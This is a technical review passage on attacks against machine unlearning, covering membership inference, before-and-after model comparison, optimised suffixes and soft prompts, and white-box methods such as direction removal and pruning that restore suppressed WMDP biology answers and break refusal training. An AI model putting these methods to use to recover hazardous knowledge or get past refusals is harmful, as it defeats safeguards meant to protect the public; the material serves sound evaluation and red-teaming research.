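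By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised a quantity that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

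The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and against hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### What an attacker may have to work with

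An attacker can know the unlearning method without having the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. What else an attacker has depends on how the developers released the model and whose data they removed.

| Resource | What an attacker can do with it | A situation that grants it |
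|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the replies | Using a hosted chatbot |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model finds an answer that it doesn't give | Using a programming interface that returns token probabilities |
| Activations | Look for knowledge that doesn't reach the output | Auditing a model through an interface that exposes its internal states |
| Weights | Compute gradients, edit the model and train it further | Downloading an open model |
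| Original checkpoint | Compare the model before and after unlearning | Hosting a client's model and receiving each new version, or having downloaded an open model before its developer unlearned anything |
| Part of the forget set | Build tests around the deleted examples, or fine-tune on them | Being the person or publisher who asked for the deletion |
| Unlearning code | Repeat the procedure on other models | Reading a research group's public code |

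An attacker may have one of these resources and lack another. A novelist who asks a company to remove her book has the whole forget set but may only be able to query the model, while someone who downloads the weights may not know what the developer deleted. Nasr and colleagues sort attackers into three levels, by whether they see only the generated text, the text and the output scores, or the whole model. That scheme leaves out the last three rows of the table, which are specific to unlearning. An attacker who has the code and some suitable data can run the unlearning on their own models and see what traces it leaves.

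### Rehearsing the unlearning

Membership inference, which MUSE uses for its privacy score, is the clearest case of an attack that improves when the attacker can practice it beforehand. The attacker already has an example, such as a patient's record, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, confirming that a patient's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

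Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set and tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger gives the attacker an example from the forget set, and on tails, a similar example that the model never saw. The attacker has to tell which kind it is. The attacker also gets the unlearned model, knows the training and unlearning algorithms, and can draw more data of the same kind. If unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker would be right only half the time.

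Most earlier tests of unlearning used one attack for all examples. They trained a single classifier to separate forgotten examples from unseen ones by the model's loss or confidence. Hayes and colleagues instead build a separate test for each example. They adapted it from an existing attack on ordinary models, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), and call their version U-LiRA. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, it works as follows:

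1. The attacker draws many datasets that include the example and trains a model on each.
2. The attacker runs the developer's unlearning algorithm on each of these models to remove the example.
3. The attacker also trains models on the same datasets without the example.
4. For every model, the attacker records the probability $w$ that it gives to the correct label and converts it to $\phi(w) = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$. This stretches out the values near 0 and 1, so that a bell curve fits them better.
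5. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models, with mean $\mu_f$ and variance $\sigma_f^2$, and another to the values from the models that never saw the example, with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$.
6. The attacker queries the real target model for the same value, $o$, and computes

$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}$$

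where $\mathcal{N}(o;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height of the bell curve at $o$. If $p$ is above one half, the attacker concludes that the example was in the training data and the developer later unlearned it.

The test relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. According to the lemma, the most powerful way to decide between two explanations, for any given rate of false alarms, is to compare how probable each makes the observation. Ideally, the attacker would compare the probability of the model's full set of weights under each explanation, but nobody can compute those probabilities, so U-LiRA uses the model's output on the one example instead.

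Each example needs its own test, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose the target model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of two photographs, so $o$ is about 2.9 for both. The first photograph is unusual. Models that never saw it average 1 on the converted scale, and models that unlearned it average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, so $p$ is about 0.87. The second photograph is easy to classify. Models that never saw it average 3, and models that unlearned it average 5, with the same standard deviation, so $p$ is about 0.11. A test that uses only the output would give both photographs the same result, although their values of $p$ support opposite conclusions.

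### How much the shared attack missed

Hayes and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They then made 40 copies of each classifier and unlearned a different random set of 200 images from each copy, always from the same class. Half of the resulting 10,240 models were rehearsal models and half were targets. For each image in that class, they used 128 rehearsal models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

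For comparison, they used the best shared attack they could find in earlier papers. It had an advantage, because it trained its classifier on the target model's own outputs for half of the forgotten images and was tested on the rest. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the shared attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA beat guessing by two to three times as much, which puts its accuracy at up to 60% or 65%.

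Unlearning removed more than four fifths of the attacker's original advantage of 28 percentage points when measured with the shared attack, but only between half and two thirds when measured with the per-example attack. The methods therefore helped much less than the weaker, shared attack suggested. But both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so a developer who only wants to choose between methods may be able to use the shared attack, which takes less compute.

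The averages also hide large differences between images. Under every unlearning method, some forgotten images became easier to identify. Unlearning also affected people who hadn't asked for it. After gradient difference, which Hayes and colleagues call NegGrad+, the attack did better on nearly 70% of the images in the retain set. They suggest this happens because many methods train further on the retain set, which makes the model memorise it more thoroughly.

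Hayes and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 300 made-up items: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of private information about individuals, and 100 false or adversarial answers. The model memorised all 300 well enough to reproduce them under greedy decoding. They then made the model unlearn one group at a time, either by gradient ascent on that group or by further training on the retain set.

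When models were unlearned by further training on the retain set, the per-example test stayed at 80% accuracy or above on the private information and the false answers, while the shared attack did far worse. On the random strings, the attack's success dropped after two passes of unlearning, when the models treated the strings much as models that had never seen them would. With more unlearning, the models assigned the strings too low a probability, and by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. MUSE's PrivLeak score also detects this kind of overshoot, but because it measures how well one attack works across all passages, it could miss cases where some examples overshoot and others fall short.

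This evidence for language models is fairly thin. Each test used only ten unlearned models and ten that had never seen the data, and the experiment did not cover NPO or RMU. The method also needs many training runs, which is practical when the model learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning. But models pick up the hazardous knowledge in WMDP during their original training, so the attacker would have to repeat that whole training many times.

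### When the defender or the model changes

A developer who knows about U-LiRA can try to design an unlearning method that evades it. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the random strings with a modified version of gradient ascent. They calculated how probable each string was under models that had never seen it, and stopped unlearning a string once its probability fell to that level. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Strings kept becoming less probable after they were left out, probably because unlearning the others lowered the probability the model gave to random strings in general.

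Their test also has a weakness, because it assumes that the recorded values follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the values from unlearned models cluster around two separate points but have nearly the same mean and variance as those from models that never saw the example. U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time in this case, while a version that estimated the distribution's shape from the data was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real image in their experiment, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. An evaluator who used U-LiRA without checking this assumption could repeat the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in the adversarial-example papers, which was to reuse a strong attack without adapting it.

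The test's results also vary by chance from model to model. Hayes and colleagues made 100 target models that had unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of their training data. The test gave an average probability above 0.9 that the image had been in training, but it was wrong for ten of the models. A developer who tested only one unlearned model could get one of those ten and conclude that the image was safe.

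Few real attackers could train hundreds of models to learn about one record. Hayes and colleagues defend the test by arguing that privacy is about the worst case, and that an evaluator can train that many models even if most attackers can't. But in membership inference, the attacker already has the example and learns only that the model was once trained on it, which is different from recovering knowledge. A model can reveal this by assigning the text a suspiciously low probability, even if no prompt would make it repeat a word of that text. U-LiRA is therefore a strict test of whether a model resembles the retrained reference, but a poor guide to whether suppressed facts can be recovered.

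### Comparing the model before and after

An attacker who can see the model before and after unlearning may learn what the developer deleted, even without knowing the method. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this attack unlearning inversion. In one version, the attacker is a cloud company that hosts a client's image classifier and receives the new weights each time the client updates it.

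Training changes the weights by following the gradient of the loss on each example. If the developer removes the influence of one image, the difference between the old weights $\theta$ and the new weights $\theta_u$ gives a rough estimate of that image's gradient. The attacker then searches for an image $x'$ that would produce a similar one:

$$\min_{x'}\; -\cos\big(g(x'),\,\theta-\theta_u\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

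$g(x')$ is the gradient that the candidate image produces in the old model, and the cosine measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the difference in weights. $\mathrm{TV}(x')$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search away from random noise, and $\gamma$ sets how much this term counts.

The search usually produced a picture with a recognisable object when the developer had unlearned a single image by an approximate method that takes one gradient step. When the developer had retrained the model instead, the pictures were clear only if the training set was tiny, with as few as eight images in one test, because the large amount of randomness in retraining obscures the effect of one image. Removing many images together also protected them, although Hu and colleagues still recovered a few recognisable ones after the approximate method had unlearned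 128 at once.

A user with only black-box access can sometimes find out which class of images the developer deleted. While the old model is still available, the user builds ten artificial images for each class that the model classifies with almost complete confidence. After the update, the user sends them again and looks for the class with the largest fall in confidence. Hu and colleagues tried this on a classifier with ten classes and about 50 training images in each, deleting images from one class at a time:

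| Share of the class deleted | Classes identified after approximate unlearning | Classes identified after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last column shows that these attacks can succeed even when forgetting is complete, so their success doesn't measure incomplete forgetting. A retrained model contains nothing of the deleted images, yet comparing it with the old model reveals where they were. Making the new model forget more thoroughly won't prevent this, because the old model supplies the missing information.

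Hu and colleagues tested three ways for the developer to disguise the change, and concluded that all of them reduced accuracy too much. On average, though, fine-tuning the unlearned model on 100 additional images blurred the recovered pictures enough to pass their own standard for safety, and at a suitable learning rate it made the model more accurate. They ran this test with only one deleted image at a time, and against an attacker who did not try to get around the disguise.

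The person who asks for a deletion can also be the attacker. In December 2025, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, described a user who has their own data removed and queries the model before and after, as anyone might who wanted to check that the company had complied. The user then looks for other people's data in what remains. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack measures the change in the model's confidence,

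$$\Delta(x,y) = \theta^u(x)_y - \theta^o(x)_y$$

where $\theta^o(x)_y$ is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label and $\theta^u(x)_y$ is the probability from the unlearned model. The model has memorised the images in its retain set, so its confidence in them hardly moves. Its confidence in images that it never saw depends on general patterns, and removing data disturbs those more. A change from 0.97 to 0.96 would therefore suggest that an image was in the training data, and a change from 0.70 to 0.55 that it was not.

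To decide how large a change is typical, the attacker trains models on similar data, unlearns part of it and fits two bell curves to the results, much as in U-LiRA. But Xue and colleagues fit one pair of curves for all examples instead of a separate pair for each. This takes much less computation, but by the reasoning of Hayes and colleagues, it probably also weakens the attack. Xue and colleagues report that the attack works on several image datasets and types of network.

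For hazardous knowledge, comparing the original and unlearned models gives an attacker less, because anyone with the original can just ask it. The comparison is more useful to an evaluator. Subtracting the weights of a model unlearned with RMU from those of the original would show that RMU changed only three layers, so the evaluator would know where to start a white-box attack.

### If the old model goes offline

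Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that an attacker rarely sees both of the models needed for these comparisons, because companies usually overwrite the old version as soon as the unlearned one is ready, to comply with the law.

This stops people who arrive after the update, but not a user who saved the old model's outputs. A user who is about to request a deletion knows that an update is coming, and the attack of Xue and colleagues only requires the old model's confidence on the images of interest, which the user can record in advance. The developer also can't withdraw an earlier version from a hosting company that kept a copy, or from the public if the weights were open.

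Zheng and colleagues also found that an attacker can use the new model alone to learn what kind of data the developer deleted, at least when the developer removed an entire class. Their black-box attack repeatedly changes random inputs to find ones that the model assigns strongly to each class. The resulting predictions for the deleted class look different from those for the other classes. If each class in a face-recognition system is one person, the attack could reveal who asked to be removed. A model retrained without that person's data would not have learned to recognise them either, so an attacker might identify the missing class even after perfect unlearning.

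## What can optimised prompts and embeddings recover?

An attacker who doesn't change a model's weights can still search for the input that reveals the most. They measure how close each attempt comes to the forgotten answer and use the result to choose the next one, instead of writing hostile prompts by hand.

### Searching for a suffix

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, built the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, which adds a short string of tokens to the end of an ordinary question. It looks for the suffix that makes the right answer most probable:

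$$\min_{q\in V^n}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i\mid x,\,q,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $q$ is a suffix of $n$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$, $y$ is the right answer, which is $H$ tokens long, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. The attacker has to know the answers to the questions used for optimisation.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{51}$ suffixes of ten tokens, too many to try them all. Yuan and colleagues therefore used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method from jailbreak research. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to find replacement tokens that might make the answer more probable, tries a number of them, and keeps the best. The resulting suffix usually looks like nonsense. Yuan and colleagues fit one suffix to several questions at once so that it might also work on others.

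The tests covered three kinds of attacker. The first has the test questions and optimises the suffix on them. The second knows only whom the model was meant to forget, and optimises the suffix on other questions about that person, written by GPT-4. The third doesn't know who that person is, and has to use questions about other people. In each case the attacker computes gradients on either the unlearned model or the original model before unlearning.

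For the test, Yuan and colleagues used NPO to make ten unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each meant to forget one person from RWKU, a benchmark of questions about 200 real famous people. Plain NPO lowered the overlap between the models' answers and the right answers from 76.9% to 40.3%. For comparison with the optimised suffixes, they had GPT-4 rewrite the test questions in the style of the most effective of RWKU's nine types of hand-designed attack.

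The optimised suffixes raised the overlap score by up to 15.25 percentage points compared with plain questions. The gains were smaller when the attacker didn't have the test questions or didn't know the target, but the suffixes still did better than GPT-4's rewritten questions. One model was meant to forget Stephen King. When asked where his family settled when he was 11, it named a town in Connecticut, and it answered "Ohio" to GPT-4's hostile version of the question. With the optimised suffix, it gave the right answer, Durham, Maine. The same suffix also recovered the title of one of King's books.

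The paper's abstract claims that the attack recovers the forgotten knowledge in 55.2% of the questions. However, the experiment measured average word overlap, which the attack raised by 15.25 points, from about 40 to about 55. The 55.2% therefore seems to be an overlap score rather than a share of questions, and most of that overlap was there before the attack. Ren and colleagues cite a similar figure from the paper's introduction, saying that 54% of the forgotten knowledge was recovered, which makes the attack sound much stronger than it was.

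Suffixes fitted to the original model worked about as well on the unlearned model as suffixes fitted to it directly, and they worked better on new questions about the same person. Keeping the unlearned weights private would therefore not have stopped the attack. But the search needs the original model's weights to compute gradients, and an attacker who has those weights has no reason to attack the unlearned model, so the result is more useful as evidence about NPO. If a suffix that strengthens the right answer in the original model also does so after unlearning, NPO has probably left intact much of the mechanism that the original model used to produce the answer.

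### Optimising vectors instead of words

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a vector called an embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, skipped the tokens and optimised extra vectors directly. Such vectors are often called soft tokens, and they need not correspond to any word. At each step $t$, the attack updates them by

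$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}(F(e_x \,\Vert\, e^{t}),\, y)\big)$$

where $e_x$ is the embedded question, $\Vert$ joins the two sequences of vectors, $F$ is the model with its weights frozen, $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the model's output and a target reply $y$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Since the vectors can change by any amount, the attack can follow the gradient directly instead of testing one replacement token after another.

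Schwinn and colleagues trained the vectors to elicit an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", rather than the forgotten answer itself. They then checked whether the model went on to give the right answer.

The main test used "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 short-answer questions, ordinary Llama 2 got 34.5% right and the unlearned model got 3.6%. The best attack recovered 17 correct answers (30.9%), compared with the original model's 19.

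The attack had more chances to find the right answer than the tests without an attack, so the scores are not directly comparable, even though they suggest almost complete recovery. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if the right answer appeared in any of the replies they collected under attack. In the best version of the attack, they also read out text from the model's intermediate layers. The scores without an attack came from a single try. When they added repeated sampling to the attack, it reached 38.2%, higher than the original model's score.

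Adding vectors made the attack less effective. When all questions shared the same set, its success rate fell from 30.9% with one vector to 25.5% with twenty. Fitting separate vectors to each question also worked less well than sharing them. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the optimiser gets better at producing the affirmative opening without making the right answer more likely to follow.

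This attack requires the model's weights, so only the developer, an auditor who has been given them, or someone who has downloaded an open model can mount it. A chatbot user can't, because the service accepts only text and converts it to embeddings itself. In a separate test, Schwinn and colleagues used the attack to break a model's refusals and needed only a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning took.

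Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that even without such an attack, the Harry Potter model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they used the usual chat format and reworded the questions by hand.

### Evolving prompts from the replies

A chatbot user can't compute gradients but can keep rewriting the prompts that came closest to working. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated this with two helper models, both copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One rewrites prompts, and the other scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the hidden answer it reveals.

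The search starts with 1,500 rewritten versions of a plain question. If none succeeds, the rewriting model produces 80 new versions of each of the 20 best, and the process continues with fewer prompts for up to five rounds, or 4,220 prompts in total. The rewriting model tries a completely different approach if a prompt scored below 0.3, keeps the main idea if it scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and makes only small changes if it scored above 0.8.

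Rybak and colleagues tested this on 400 TOFU questions with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, and on 100 WMDP biology questions with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded at least once. The middle column for each benchmark shows the results of sampling 1,000 replies without optimising the prompt.

| Unlearning method | TOFU: plain question | TOFU: 1,000 samples | TOFU: REBEL | WMDP: plain question | WMDP: 1,000 samples | WMDP: REBEL |
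|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

REBEL could use about four times as many attempts as the sampling attack, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Increasing the samples from 500 to 1,000 raised the TOFU score for NPO only from 17.75% to 18.75%. Variety in the prompts seems to matter more than repeatedly refining them. When Rybak and colleagues compared several search schedules, they found most of the successful prompts in the early rounds.

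NPO and SimNPO scored similarly on standard measures of forgetting, but REBEL recovered far more from SimNPO than from NPO on TOFU, and the reverse on WMDP.

The low WMDP scores for SimNPO and gradient difference don't necessarily show that the knowledge is gone, though. The attack succeeds if any prompt it tries makes the right option the most probable one, so even a model that guessed at random each time would soon be right. Staying near 30% after thousands of prompts suggests that these models keep choosing the same option whatever the question, which they could do even if they still had the knowledge.

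The TOFU version requires only sending prompts and reading replies, while the WMDP version also requires reading the probabilities of the four options. Both versions need the right answers to score each attempt. A person who has asked a company to delete their own data could supply those answers, but a stranger trying to find out a fact they don't know would have no score to guide the search.

### When the attack supplies the answer

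Rybak and colleagues argue that if a model has truly forgotten something, no prompt should reliably bring it back. But a prompt can also supply the answer. The model they use to rewrite prompts is given the true answer and sometimes includes part of it, despite instructions not to.

In one of their examples, the question asks where a fictitious author, Hina Ameen, grew up, and the right answer is Karachi. The unlearned model had already answered Karachi to the plain question, but the scoring model gave that reply only 0.20 and did not count it as a leak. The search continued, and the prompt that was counted as a success asked the model to imagine a childhood in Karachi. A model with no knowledge of Ameen could have repeated the city and made up the rest.

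For WMDP, Rybak and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to add keywords distinctive of the correct option and to argue against the strongest wrong one, so some of the 93% success rate may come from hints in the prompts. They say the scoring model's errors mostly make the success rates too low, and in a manual check they found no false positives among the highest scores. But that check compared the replies with the hidden answers, so it would not catch a reply that had copied its answer from the prompt.

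Optimised vectors can carry far more information than a prompt. Chen and colleagues showed this by training soft tokens to make a model produce random strings of characters, which it couldn't have learned from its training data. A single soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Some searches failed and had to restart from a different point, but none more than ten times.

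This is possible because a soft token can store a lot of information. Chen and colleagues drew each character from a set of 94, so specifying 150 of them takes about 980 bits. One soft token in a Llama model of this size contains 4,096 adjustable numbers, which could store that much even at one bit per number. A suffix of ten ordinary Llama 3 tokens can carry at most about 170 bits, enough for 26 random characters. That makes ordinary suffixes safer for testing, but choosing one town from a thousand takes only ten bits, so even a nonsense suffix could carry a short answer if the attacker fitted it to one question.

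Chen and colleagues then tested whether soft tokens could distinguish a model that had learned TOFU's facts from one that hadn't. They trained soft tokens to elicit each correct answer, doubling the number of tokens whenever the search failed, up to 16. If unlearning had removed the facts, the unlearned models should have needed more soft tokens than models that still knew them. The table gives the average number needed.

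| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU, before unlearning | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 3.40 | 3.33 |

The attack produced the answers about as easily from models that had never been trained on the fictitious authors as from models that had. None of the differences was statistically significant, including those for four other unlearning methods. With more optimisation steps, Chen and colleagues could elicit every answer using only one or two vectors.

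The number of vectors is a crude measure, and it varied so much between questions that a small real difference could have gone unnoticed. Another measure, such as how quickly the search succeeds, might separate the models better. Chen and colleagues tried training a classifier to tell the models apart using the optimised vectors, but it was unreliable on the unlearned models.

This finding applies most directly to attacks that use the answer as the target. Ren and colleagues describe Schwinn and colleagues' attack this way, but its targets left the answer out. Optimisation therefore had no direct way to encode the answer in the vectors, although Schwinn and colleagues didn't check whether forcing an agreeable opening also made the model invent more.

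Chen and colleagues' results mean only that this kind of attack can't show whether a model has forgotten something. They don't conclude that the unlearning methods worked, and they note that rewording or fine-tuning defeats many of them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this criticism. It reports that some evaluations reteach the model the forgotten material during the test, and recommends that evaluations add as little new information as possible.

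### Controls

The most direct control is to run the same attack on the retrained reference and count only the additional information it recovers from the unlearned model. The evaluator has to repeat the whole search on the reference, with the same number of attempts. Reusing the prompts that worked on the unlearned model would be unfair, since they might fail on the reference only because the search fitted them to another model.

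Rybak and colleagues report no such test for TOFU, so it is unclear how much of SimNPO's 60% they would also have recovered from a model never trained on TOFU's fictional authors. WMDP has no retrained reference, but an evaluator could run the same search with a wrong option as the target for each question. If the model chose wrong options about as often as right ones, the attack would be measuring how easy the model is to steer.

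Another control is to fit the attack to some questions and test it on others, because vectors trained on one set of questions can't easily contain the answers to another. Schwinn and colleagues trained shared vectors on a quarter of their Harry Potter questions and recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, close to the 30.9% they got when they trained and tested on the same questions. The sample was small, though, and 28.6% is only about 12 answers.

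They ran the same test on TOFU with a model that had unlearned two authors. The overlap between the model's answers and the right answers rose from less than 0.3 to as much as 0.52 on questions the attack had not trained on. But TOFU's answers often repeat the wording of the question, so a model that switches from gibberish or refusals to fluent sentences could score higher even if it got the facts wrong. A reference model would show how much of the increase came from wording alone.

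Yuan and colleagues ran a stricter test using suffixes trained on questions about people other than the one being tested. A suffix trained on questions about Stephen King is unlikely to contain facts about Justin Bieber. The gains in this test are smaller than the 15.25-point maximum, but they are better evidence that the model still has the knowledge.

REBEL can't use held-out questions in the same way, because it searches for a new prompt for every question. An evaluator could instead take a style of prompt that worked on one set of questions, remove details specific to those questions, and apply it unchanged to another set. Hiding the answer from the rewriting model would also help, but the scores would still guide the search towards the answer. With thousands of scored attempts, the search could find a short answer by elimination, even if the model had never learned it.

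## How is a white-box attack fitted to a particular unlearning method?

An attacker with white-box access can ask an ordinary question and interfere with the model's computation, instead of searching for a clever prompt. If they know how the unlearning method keeps the model from answering, they can look for that mechanism and switch it off. Switching it off usually adds little information about the answers, so there is much less doubt than with optimised prompts and soft tokens about whether the attack itself supplied the answer.

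In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks, most of which they adapted from work on breaking refusal training. By their strict standard, unlearning fails as a safety measure if even one method can recover much of the lost accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little to do with the forgotten knowledge.

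Łucki and colleagues attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU. They made the second with NPO, adding a retain loss because NPO alone quickly ruined the model when the forget set covered such a broad subject. For comparison, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the third to refuse hazardous questions. DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Nobody expects refusal training to remove knowledge, so a method that does remove it should resist the attacks much better than DPO.

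NPO and DPO both need questions and answers, but WMDP supplies only texts, such as scientific papers. Łucki and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to turn the texts into multiple-choice questions. For hazardous questions, both methods trained the model to avoid the correct answer, and DPO also trained it to prefer one of 80 stock refusals.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The last row gives MMLU accuracy before any attack.

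| Attack | No unlearning | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading intermediate layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Removing directions | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Enhanced GCG | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
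| MMLU, no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

### Reading answers from intermediate layers

A language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token it processes. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion after each layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

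This attack works if the model still computes the right answer and suppresses it only near the output. In the original Zephyr, the right letter becomes readable at layer 19 of 32. The attack recovered the most from the refusal-trained model, with accuracy at the best layer of 48.2% in the paper's results table but 56% in its text. RMU stayed close to chance at every layer.

An evaluator who stopped there would not know whether RMU had removed the knowledge, although Li and colleagues concluded from their own classifiers that it had. RMU disturbs the activations in a few early layers, long before the answer would normally become readable. The later layers may still store the facts but be unable to use them because their input is corrupted. The answer would then be missing from the activations even though the knowledge was still in the weights.

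### Removing a direction

If corrupted input is the problem, removing the corruption should restore the answers. RMU's loss pulls the activations on hazardous text towards one fixed vector, so the corruption should lie mostly along one direction. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) had described RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous text, and found that removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence.

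Łucki and colleagues looked for a separate direction at each layer. They ran the original and unlearned models on the questions written from the forget set and took the average difference between their activations:

$$d_l = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_l^{u}(x) - h_l^{o}(x)\right], \qquad \hat{d}_l = \frac{d_l}{\lVert d_l\rVert}$$

where $h_l^{u}(x)$ is the activation of the unlearned model after layer $l$ and $h_l^{o}(x)$ that of the original. When the unlearned model answers a question, the attacker replaces each activation $h_l$ with

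$$h_l - (h_l\cdot\hat{d}_l)\,\hat{d}_l$$

which deletes the part that lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone. Zephyr's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the attack removes one of them at each layer.

That was enough to raise the RMU model's score to 64.7%. The original model scored 64.4%, but a 0.3-point difference is well within chance on a test of this size. Removing a single direction across all layers, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, gave 54.2%, so choosing a direction for each layer added about ten points.

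This is strong evidence of suppression. The attack changes no weights and removes the same directions whatever the question, so it can't supply the right letter for hundreds of different questions. It also left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.3%, so the gain on biology didn't come from repairing general damage to the model.

The same attack recovered less from NPO and did more damage. The NPO model's biology score rose to 45.1%, and its MMLU score fell from 52.1% to 45.6%. NPO's loss contains no fixed vector, so the method doesn't force its effects into one direction. The average difference between the two models probably mixes suppression with other changes, and deleting it also removes some useful information.

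### Pruning the weights that do the suppressing

Pruning means setting some of a model's weights to zero. It can undo unlearning if a small set of weights suppresses the hazardous answers and does little else.

To find such weights, Łucki and colleagues used a measure called SNIP, which scores a weight $w$ by

$$\left| w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

This score estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight were zero. The attack computes it on WMDP's forget set and again on MMLU, then prunes the weights that matter on the forget set but not on MMLU. The paper describes these as neurons that only help to store hazardous knowledge, which is confusing, because deleting stored knowledge would lower the model's accuracy on WMDP. In an unlearned model, the weights that matter only on hazardous text would include the ones that unlearning changed to block the answers.

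Pruning 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model raised accuracy by at least ten points in each case. These proportions are small, but 0.9% of a model this size is still more than 60 million weights.

### An input search redesigned for RMU

Li and colleagues tested RMU against GCG, which optimises a nonsense suffix, and reported that RMU withstood the attack. Łucki and colleagues traced that result to a mismatch between GCG and RMU. Under RMU, a hazardous term distorts the activations of every later token. The suffix comes after the question, so the distortion has already begun by the time the model reaches it. The distortion also interferes with GCG's search for a suffix.

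Their version, enhanced GCG, therefore optimises a prefix to stop the model from recognising the question as hazardous. It also gives more weight to the loss on early tokens. The search used six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not, and it produced a prefix that also works on other questions. The prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

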